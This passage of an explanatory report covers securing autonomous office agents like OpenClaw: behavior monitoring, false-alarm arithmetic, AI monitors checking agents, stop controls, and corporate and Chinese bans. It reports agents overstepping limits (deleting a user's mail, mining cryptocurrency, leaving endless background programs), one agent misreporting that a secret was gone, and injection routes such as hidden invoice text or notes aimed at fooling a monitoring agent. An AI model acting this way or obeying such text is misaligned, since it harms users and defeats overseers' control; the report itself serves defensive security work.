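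Shared accounts also make tools that monitor people's habits less effective. These tools build a profile of when and from where someone usually logs in and how much they download, then raise an alert when the account departs from it. Suppose the analyst's agent starts working through old invoices overnight. The tool raises an alert every night for the first week. The security team finds a harmless agent and silences the alerts, or the tool gradually adjusts its profile until night work counts as normal. A thief who logs in with the analyst's password at three in the morning will then attract no attention.

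Location data causes a similar problem. If the agent runs on a rented server abroad while the analyst reads her mail at home, her account appears to be in two countries at once. That is a standard warning sign of a stolen password, so the agent would set off a false alarm every working day.

Giving the agent its own account fixes much of this. The analyst's profile reflects only her habits again, and the agent gets its own. The rebuilt invoice agent opens the same mail folder, order list and spreadsheet each morning. This routine is more regular than any person's, so a departure from it is easier to notice. A separate account helps less with a general assistant, which has no such routine because it gets different requests every day.

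Riley reports that Microsoft is extending its agent identities to the local agents it detects, including unknown ones. An identity helps with this step only if the agent's actions are recorded under it. If the agent keeps using the analyst's token, the mail server will still record its actions under her name. A company that can't tell the agent's actions from the analyst's has good reason to apply Microsoft's rule and keep out agents it can't monitor.

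### Recording what the agent read and did

The mail server's log shows that a payroll file left the company, but not why. To find out, an investigator needs the invoice with the white text, the tool calls that followed, the account the agent used for each one, and the results. OpenClaw's transcript should contain most of this, but the original agent could edit the folder that holds it. The company therefore needs to copy the transcript, as the agent writes it, to a machine the agent can't reach.

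Independent records are useful even when the transcript is good. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash wrongly reported that a secret was gone. Checking the mail server would have shown that it was still there.

Detailed records add a security risk, because they can contain whatever the agent read, including payroll extracts and bank details. Someone could steal that data from the archive, so the company has to limit who can open it and decide how long to keep the records.

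Records of an agent's activity can't help stop harm unless somebody checks them in time. OpenAI found its test agents' message boards too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. If the reader's account on Krebs on Security is right, ordinary network monitoring at Alibaba caught the model that tried to mine cryptocurrency, without anyone needing to know what it was trying to do. That is only one case, though, and nobody can report the incidents that every monitor missed.

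### Risk scores and false alarms

Judging whether an action is harmful is the hardest step, because most harmful actions also have innocent uses. Microsoft's October tools include a continuously updated risk score for each agent. According to Digital Matters, the score uses records of logins, data, devices, cloud services, networks and the running agent itself, and rises when the agent's behavior drifts from what its user or organization intended.

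As the score rises, the system can reduce the agent's access in steps. Besides making the agent read-only or requiring human approval, it can limit which data and network paths the agent may use, or end temporary access early. Abdo, who runs Microsoft's identity and network access business, said that evidence changes the risk, which in turn changes the policy.

The analyst's agent works on invoices, so a search for payroll files would be a plausible reason to raise the score, as would an email to an unfamiliar address. But if the agent falsely enters "match" beside an overcharged invoice, it uses only its usual files and spreadsheet. To notice the problem, a monitor would have to repeat the agent's work by comparing the invoice with the order.

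Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful behavior is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and five are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 100 harmless sessions a day and four or five harmful ones.

| | Sessions a day | Alerts a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 5 | 4.5 |
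| Harmless | 9,995 | About 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 104 |

Only 4.5 of the 104 daily alerts, or roughly 4%, are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 26 hours a day, more than three full-time employees could do. Reviewers would see about 22 false alarms for every real alert, and would probably start dismissing alerts too quickly. The detector would also miss one harmful session every two days.

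Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alerts that are real far more than catching the remaining harmful sessions would. If the detector caught all five harmful sessions but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, just under 5% of alerts would be real. If it kept missing 10% of the harmful sessions but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 31% would be real. Alerts also become less reliable as harmful sessions become rarer. If better permissions made harmful sessions ten times rarer, only about one alert in 220 would be real at the detector's original error rates.

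Whether the company should block sessions automatically also depends on the cost of mistakes. In the original example, automatic blocking stops about 100 harmless sessions a day. If each wrongful block costs $20 in lost time, the daily total is $2,000. Blocking then pays for itself if each harmful session it stops would have cost more than about $440. Leaking a payroll file would almost certainly cost more. An employee who runs ten sessions a day would face a wrongful block about once every two working weeks, which is annoying but probably bearable.

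Whether to block an agent automatically depends partly on how much harm a wrongful block would do. Stopping an agent halfway through the monthly payroll could leave some employees unpaid, and stopping one that is repairing a web server could keep a shop offline. A company can reasonably automate responses that are easy to reverse, such as holding an outgoing message, and require a person's decision before stopping an agent that does critical work. Reducing an agent's access in steps fits this approach well, provided the first step prevents the harm in question.

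A company can also avoid much of the problem by writing narrow rules. The rebuilt invoice agent never needs to send email, so an alert on any attempt should cause hardly any false alarms. This is another advantage of giving an agent one small job, because the company can say in advance what would be abnormal. It can't do that for an assistant that books travel, answers mail and edits contracts.

### Guardian Agents and the doubts about them

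Microsoft uses more AI to deal with the number of alerts. When an agent's risk score changes, Microsoft's Guardian Agents investigate and can either recommend containing the agent or contain it themselves. Riley reports that people keep control of the policies and approval rules. The Guardian Agents belong to Perception, Microsoft's system of security agents, which became generally available on November 17.

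Perception also has a Triage Agent that gives a verdict on security alerts and explains its reasons. Microsoft (2026) says the agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. If it handled the same share of the 104 alerts in the example, people would have about 21 left to check from scratch. That would cut the work from 26 hours to a little over five, plus any time spent reviewing the agent's verdicts.

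However, the 80% measures the share of alerts the agent handles, not how often it is right. An agent that called every alert harmless could handle all of them. The agent would handle about 3.6 real alerts a day, and if it wrongly dismissed one in ten, the company would miss another harmful session roughly every three days. Microsoft quotes a security architect at TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, who praises the agent's "helpful foundation" for decisions, but this praise doesn't show how often the agent is wrong.

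The argument for speed is stronger. Microsoft describes recent phishing activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000, while a similar campaign a year earlier ran for about fourteen days. Those attackers came from outside, and Microsoft chose the example to promote its product. Still, a company whose staff need a day to read an alert can't stop an attack that lasts 85 minutes, and the payroll email would take the analyst's agent only a few minutes.

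The main doubt about this monitoring is that it relies on one AI to check another. A Guardian Agent that investigates the analyst's agent may have to read the invoice with the hidden instruction. Text that misleads one model may also mislead the other, especially if both come from the same developer. An attacker could also write text aimed at the Guardian Agent, such as a note claiming that the finance director has already approved the transfer. Nadella's warning that a second model is as opaque as the first applies to Microsoft's own product.

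Guardian Agents' power to contain other agents also makes them a target. An attacker who could make harmless agents look dangerous might cause the Guardian Agents to shut down much of a company's work, without having to steal anything. This is a reason to limit what Guardian Agents can do on their own and to hold them to the same rules as any other privileged agent.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning relies on that reasoning to reflect what the agent is doing. In one of Aikido's tests, the agent wrote that canceling another member's booking was wrong, and a monitor could have used that sentence to stop it. But, as Nadella warned, a model's stated reasoning may not be faithful. Gallot wants future controls to explain why an agent acts, which will be difficult for the same reason. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.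 Stated reasoning is therefore useful grounds for suspecting an agent but much weaker grounds for clearing it.

Most public claims about how well these tools work come from Microsoft, and outsiders have had little time to test them. Digital Matters, citing Bishop (2026), *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reported that the risk controls were in private preview in October. They require either Microsoft 365 E7, at $99 per user a month, or Agent 365 with a version of Defender. In mid-November, Burgerhout found that nearly all of Microsoft's new device-management features were still previews and advised readers not to plan around the private ones. Before letting such a system block agents automatically, a company could run it for a month with blocking turned off, stage some attacks, and count the attacks it misses and the harmless sessions it would have stopped.

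### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Summer Yue noticed within minutes that her agent was deleting her mail, so detection was not her problem. She couldn't stop it from her phone. A chat message saying "stop" is more text for the model, and its effect depends on when the software passes it on and how the model responds. A reliable stop has to work without the model's cooperation. There are three main ways to do this, and each leaves something running:

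| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the OpenClaw process | New tool calls from that gateway | Programs the agent has already started, and anyone using a copied token |
| Revoke the agent's tokens | Its access to mail, files and other online services, from any computer | Changes to files on the laptop, and access through any token the company overlooked |
| Isolate the machine from the network | Uploads, emails and calls to an outside model | Programs running locally, and anyone using a copied token elsewhere |

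Someone sitting at the computer can stop the agent fastest by ending the process. But the computer may restart the gateway automatically, and a scheduled job can then set the agent to work again. An agent can also leave programs behind, such as Ash's two endless background programs.

Revoking tokens takes effect at the mail server or the company's login system, so it also shuts out a thief who has copied them. Some services accept a token until it expires, so revocation isn't always immediate. If the agent shares the analyst's account, the company may have to log the analyst out of everything too. If the agent has its own account, only the agent loses access, so the security team can act on a weaker suspicion.

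Isolation usually also cuts the agent off from its model, because the model runs on another company's servers. Without the model, the agent can't choose new actions, though a program it started earlier can keep deleting files. Security software can normally stay connected to an isolated machine, so investigators can still examine the machine. But the analyst can't use her laptop for the rest of the morning, which is another reason to run the agent on a separate machine.

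If the payroll file may be leaving the company, it is safest to isolate the machine and revoke the tokens at the same time. Investigators can then copy the transcript and memory files before anyone wipes the computer. Microsoft's researchers also recommend isolation and new credentials when outsiders can reach an agent's open connection, and they advise companies to write the procedures beforehand.

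The agent must not be able to change any of these controls. On the analyst's laptop, it can edit OpenClaw's settings, and if she has administrator rights, it might also turn off the security software. It cannot block a command that revokes a token at the mail server. According to Riley, a compromised agent in Microsoft Execution Container, one of the company's sandboxes, cannot switch off the monitoring because it runs outside the container. That protection lasts only while the agent stays inside the container.

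Somebody also has to be available to use an agent's stop controls. Nadella's emergency brake requires an authorized person, but the analyst's agent starts work at seven, when she may be asleep and the security team may not have arrived. The company can put someone on call or let software intervene first in a way that can be reversed. It can also run a drill by giving an agent a long, harmless job and timing how long the person on duty takes to stop it from a phone. If that takes ten minutes and the agent can send a file in two, the mail system needs to hold the agent's messages before sending them.

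## What organizations have done so far

Companies rarely publish the results of such drills or their internal rules for agents. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked notices, press statements, a few surveys and vendors' accounts of their own products. Bans are more clearly documented than other measures.

### Bans at technology companies

Three South Korean internet companies restricted OpenClaw in early February 2026, before Microsoft's researchers published their advice against deploying it. Financial News (2026) reported that Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told employees, including developers, that they could not freely use it within the company. Kakao said its notice covered the internal network and work devices and was meant to protect company information. According to the newspaper, these were the first bans on a specific AI tool that Korean companies had formally announced since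 the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier.

Including developers was sensible, given the credentials on their computers.

Kakao has also made OpenClaw more useful to its customers. Digital Today reported that PlayMCP, Kakao's platform for connecting AI systems to online services, works with OpenClaw. An agent can use it to reach Kakao's calendar, maps and gift shop, along with about 200 outside tools. Kakao's positions on employee and customer use are consistent, because an employee's agent could leak Kakao's own files, while a customer's agent mainly puts the customer's data at risk.

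Meta also banned OpenClaw, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). An AI system wrote this incident database entry from press coverage, so it is weak evidence for any detail. If the entry is right, Meta had a ban when Summer Yue, who worked there, lost her email that same month. As far as her posts show, the inbox was her own, so a rule about work computers wouldn't have covered it.

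It isn't clear whether these bans still apply. Companies can show staff and customers that they take security seriously by announcing a ban, but they have less reason to announce that they have relaxed it.

### China's restrictions and subsidies

China's restrictions reached further. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report of March 11, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The notices differed in strictness:

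- Some only required approval before use.
- Several told staff to report any copy they had already installed, so that their superiors could check it and possibly remove it.
- Some banned certain employees from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network.
- One, according to a single source, extended the ban to the families of military personnel.

All of this came from people who asked to remain anonymous, and the ministries Bloomberg contacted didn't immediately reply. Public warnings from the same weeks make the account more credible. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that China's industry ministry published security guidelines for OpenClaw through its vulnerability database, and that the central bank warned about AI in finance. Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm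 Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) reports that the finance industry's self-regulatory body also warned consumers and financial institutions against using the agent. A photograph in the Caixin story, taken on the day of Bloomberg's report, shows people queuing at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to have OpenClaw installed.

Local governments meanwhile moved to subsidize companies that build on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district drafted project subsidies of up to 2 million yuan and seed funding of up to 10 million yuan, and a development zone in Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan (about $727,000), according to Caixin (2026) and China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies* counted at least seven local programs within days. Some promoted companies in which a single founder works with agents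 instead of employees.

One local government, Shenzhen's Futian district, launched a localized version of OpenClaw for its own offices a few days before Bloomberg's report. According to China Daily, when someone applies to change a health permit, the agent downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives an official its opinion within minutes. Manual review could take a full working day. China Daily also reports that the agent sorts public complaints and looks for their causes, which used to take staff up to a month.

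Like the finance analyst's agent, Futian's reads documents that strangers submit, which could contain hidden instructions. But the district commissioned it for particular jobs, and in the permit case an official receives its opinion before deciding. Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the company Futian hired to develop it, said it runs within the government's external network and relies on the existing cloud security. This assurance comes from the supplier and doesn't cover what the agent can send out.

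National policy has since moved toward managed use. On April 17, China's computer emergency response team issued advice on deploying OpenClaw securely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment*. On May 8, three central bodies published guidelines to promote and standardize AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines list 19 priority uses, including e-government and banking, according to the University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026). *China's new AI rules*, by the lawyer Sarah Zhao, describes further measures in July that covered agents and other kinds of AI.

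The March notices were private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they remain in force. A state bank could comply with both the notices and the May guidelines by forbidding staff to install OpenClaw while buying an approved agent for a defined job. Supporters of exclusion recommend something similar.

### How far a ban can be enforced

The Chinese instruction to report existing copies shows how hard enforcement was in March. Employees had installed OpenClaw before their employers had a rule about it, and at least some of those employers relied on employees to report it themselves. Employees who liked their agents had an obvious reason not to.

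Detection and blocking have improved since then, partly because of tools Microsoft introduced between May and October. A company can therefore enforce a ban on the employee computers it manages much better in December than in March. It can also keep personal phones that run OpenClaw off its network if it can identify them. A ban on family members' phones depends almost entirely on people obeying it.

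Kakao said its notice covered the company's network and devices. None of the reported bans clearly covers work accounts, so an employee at home might still be able to connect an agent to one.

OpenClaw's popularity is poor evidence that bans fail. The Asia Business Daily reported in February that use was increasing as the Korean bans spread, and Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* also reported growth despite the warnings. Both describe use in general, so Kakao's ban could have worked on the company's own computers while use grew elsewhere in the country.

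The best-known survey figure on unapproved use of AI agents doesn't cover OpenClaw. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a report on AI security, reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved AI agents for work. The research firm Hypothesis Group collected the data for Microsoft from July 16 to August 11, 2025, more than three months before OpenClaw's first release.

The survey also questioned 1,725 data security leaders, not ordinary employees. They may know about the agents their tools have detected, but they can't easily count the ones people hide. Microsoft has also described the result in two ways. *Cyber Pulse* presents 29% as the share of employees using unapproved agents, whereas Vasu Jakkal, a Microsoft security executive, presented it as the share of organizations whose staff used AI tools without approval. The first description implies about 290 users of unapproved agents in a company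 with 1,000 employees, while the second counts an organization even if only one employee used an unapproved tool.

Either way, the survey suggests that unapproved use was already common enough for many security leaders to notice before OpenClaw made it easier. It can't show how many people ignore a ban on OpenClaw. To measure that, a company would have to search its accounts as well as its computers for agents, both before and after the ban.

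According to *Cyber Pulse*, 47% of organizations reported having specific security controls for generative AI in 2025. Some of those controls may only stop staff from pasting confidential text into a chatbot, so the share ready for an agent with its own access to email was probably lower.

### Microsoft's route from "virus" to product

Microsoft publicly changed course on OpenClaw within about three months. At an investor conference in early March, CEO Satya Nadella said he couldn't launch OpenClaw because people would consider it "Microsoft launching a virus", according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026). In the same answer, he called OpenClaw "a fantastic innovation". Omar Shahine, a Microsoft vice president, had already shown colleagues a personal assistant he had built on OpenClaw for his family. At the end of March, the company gave him the job of bringing such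 agents to Microsoft 365, its office software.

Microsoft had also begun testing an agent called ClawPilot with its own staff that month, according to 404 Media. GeekWire reported that by May 1 it had more than 3,000 daily users, up from 100 a week earlier. Shahine told GeekWire that making the OpenClaw-based products secure enough for companies had to be the top priority, which suggests this work was unfinished while thousands of employees were using ClawPilot.

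It is debatable whether Microsoft ignored its own advice with ClawPilot, a desktop program for employees. In February its security researchers had called OpenClaw unfit for a standard work computer, but their warning was about the unmodified software running with its user's credentials. GeekWire describes ClawPilot as based on OpenClaw, while Microsoft describes it as "inspired by OpenClaw" and designed from the start to be secure for company use.

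In June Microsoft announced the resulting product, Scout, an agent that works across email, calendars, Teams and stored files without waiting for a prompt. Microsoft's account of how it is set up is one of the more detailed that any organization has given for an OpenClaw-based agent:

- Scout has its own identity, so its actions need not appear under the user's name. Shahine's team designed its prototypes with their own mailboxes as well.
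- Every software package comes through a supply chain that Microsoft selects and signs.
- The agent runs in a container that Microsoft treats as untrusted. Its identity, tokens and rules stay outside.
- Separate software checks every tool call, every request to a model and every network connection.
- Administrators can manage Scout in Agent 365, and security teams receive the same warnings about data leaks that they get from other Microsoft 365 programs.

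This design is close to what Singapore's IMDA recommends and what Nadella asked for in October. If it works as described, a malicious skill inside the container could not copy tokens or edit rules, because neither would be stored there.

Scout still has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: it can read private files, process mail from outside, and send messages. A polite request from a fake colleague, like the one that fooled Varonis's test agent, could work without breaking out of the container. Jakob Werner, who started ClawPilot, said the team had to stop the agent from sending someone's personal information to everyone in a meeting's email thread without restricting "the possibilities down to nothing". Microsoft's account gives no figures for how often the team succeeds.

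Microsoft released Scout as an experiment for customers in its preview program. Customers have to set a device policy and formally opt in before users can install it, and the notice to administrators reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gave no date for a general release. Microsoft's commercial aims were less cautious. 404 Media obtained an internal strategy document that set out a plan to "make people addicted" to Scout before adding further functions. People who depend heavily on an agent will find it harder to give up if it later proves unsafe.

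### New priorities and the official guidance behind them

Krebs on Security wrote in March that agents were shifting organizations' security priorities. Since then, companies and their suppliers have made very uneven progress in securing them. They start by finding out which agents exist, then give them identities, control what they install, and prepare for one of them to be compromised.

Organizations have made the most progress in listing their agents. Microsoft said in March that tens of millions of agents had appeared in its Agent 365 registry during two months of preview (Fortune, 2026). A count this large suggests that the registry adds many agents automatically, and it doesn't show that anyone has reviewed them.

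Standards bodies are still working on part of the identity problem. On February 5, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST invited comments until April 2 and was still seeking advice on the demonstration when Krebs's article appeared. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned sessions to hear from finance, health care and education about the obstacles to using agents.

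Microsoft and others have already given agents their own email addresses. Microsoft's Jared Spataro told Fortune that an agent with an email address gets spam and can respond to it. An attacker has to write to the analyst to reach her agent, which reads her mail, but can write directly to an agent that has its own mailbox. A company can block this route by accepting mail for the agent only from colleagues.

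There is less evidence that companies review skills. Scout's signed packages are a strong form of review, but Microsoft has the staff to inspect what it ships. A mid-sized company could more realistically keep a short list of approved skills and block the agent from installing others. It would also have to check updates to those skills, as the MemTensor attack showed.

Planning for a compromised agent appears mostly in advice to organizations. In *Cyber Pulse*, Microsoft tells companies to add AI scenarios to their emergency plans and rehearse them. On May 1, CISA and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which covers agents in general. In a passage quoted by the AI vendor TinyFish, the agencies tell organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience,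 reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the agencies also recommend building in security from the start and using agents for lower-risk tasks first.

For the analyst's company, this would mean letting the agent compare invoices first and considering much later whether it should write to suppliers. Before the agent starts, the company would also need to know how to undo its work. The agencies don't require a ban, and their advice fits both a company that treats the agent as an insider and one that manages it like a new employee.

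Organizations have only partly addressed the warnings from March, when James Wilson of Risky Business complained that people were installing OpenClaw on personal devices without any isolation. A company can now buy tools to find such agents, follow official guidance on introducing approved ones, and copy much of Microsoft's design. But that design, the fullest example so far, is still a preview, and Microsoft sells both agents and the software to control them. These measures give little protection when an employee installs OpenClaw without approval and keeps its default settings.
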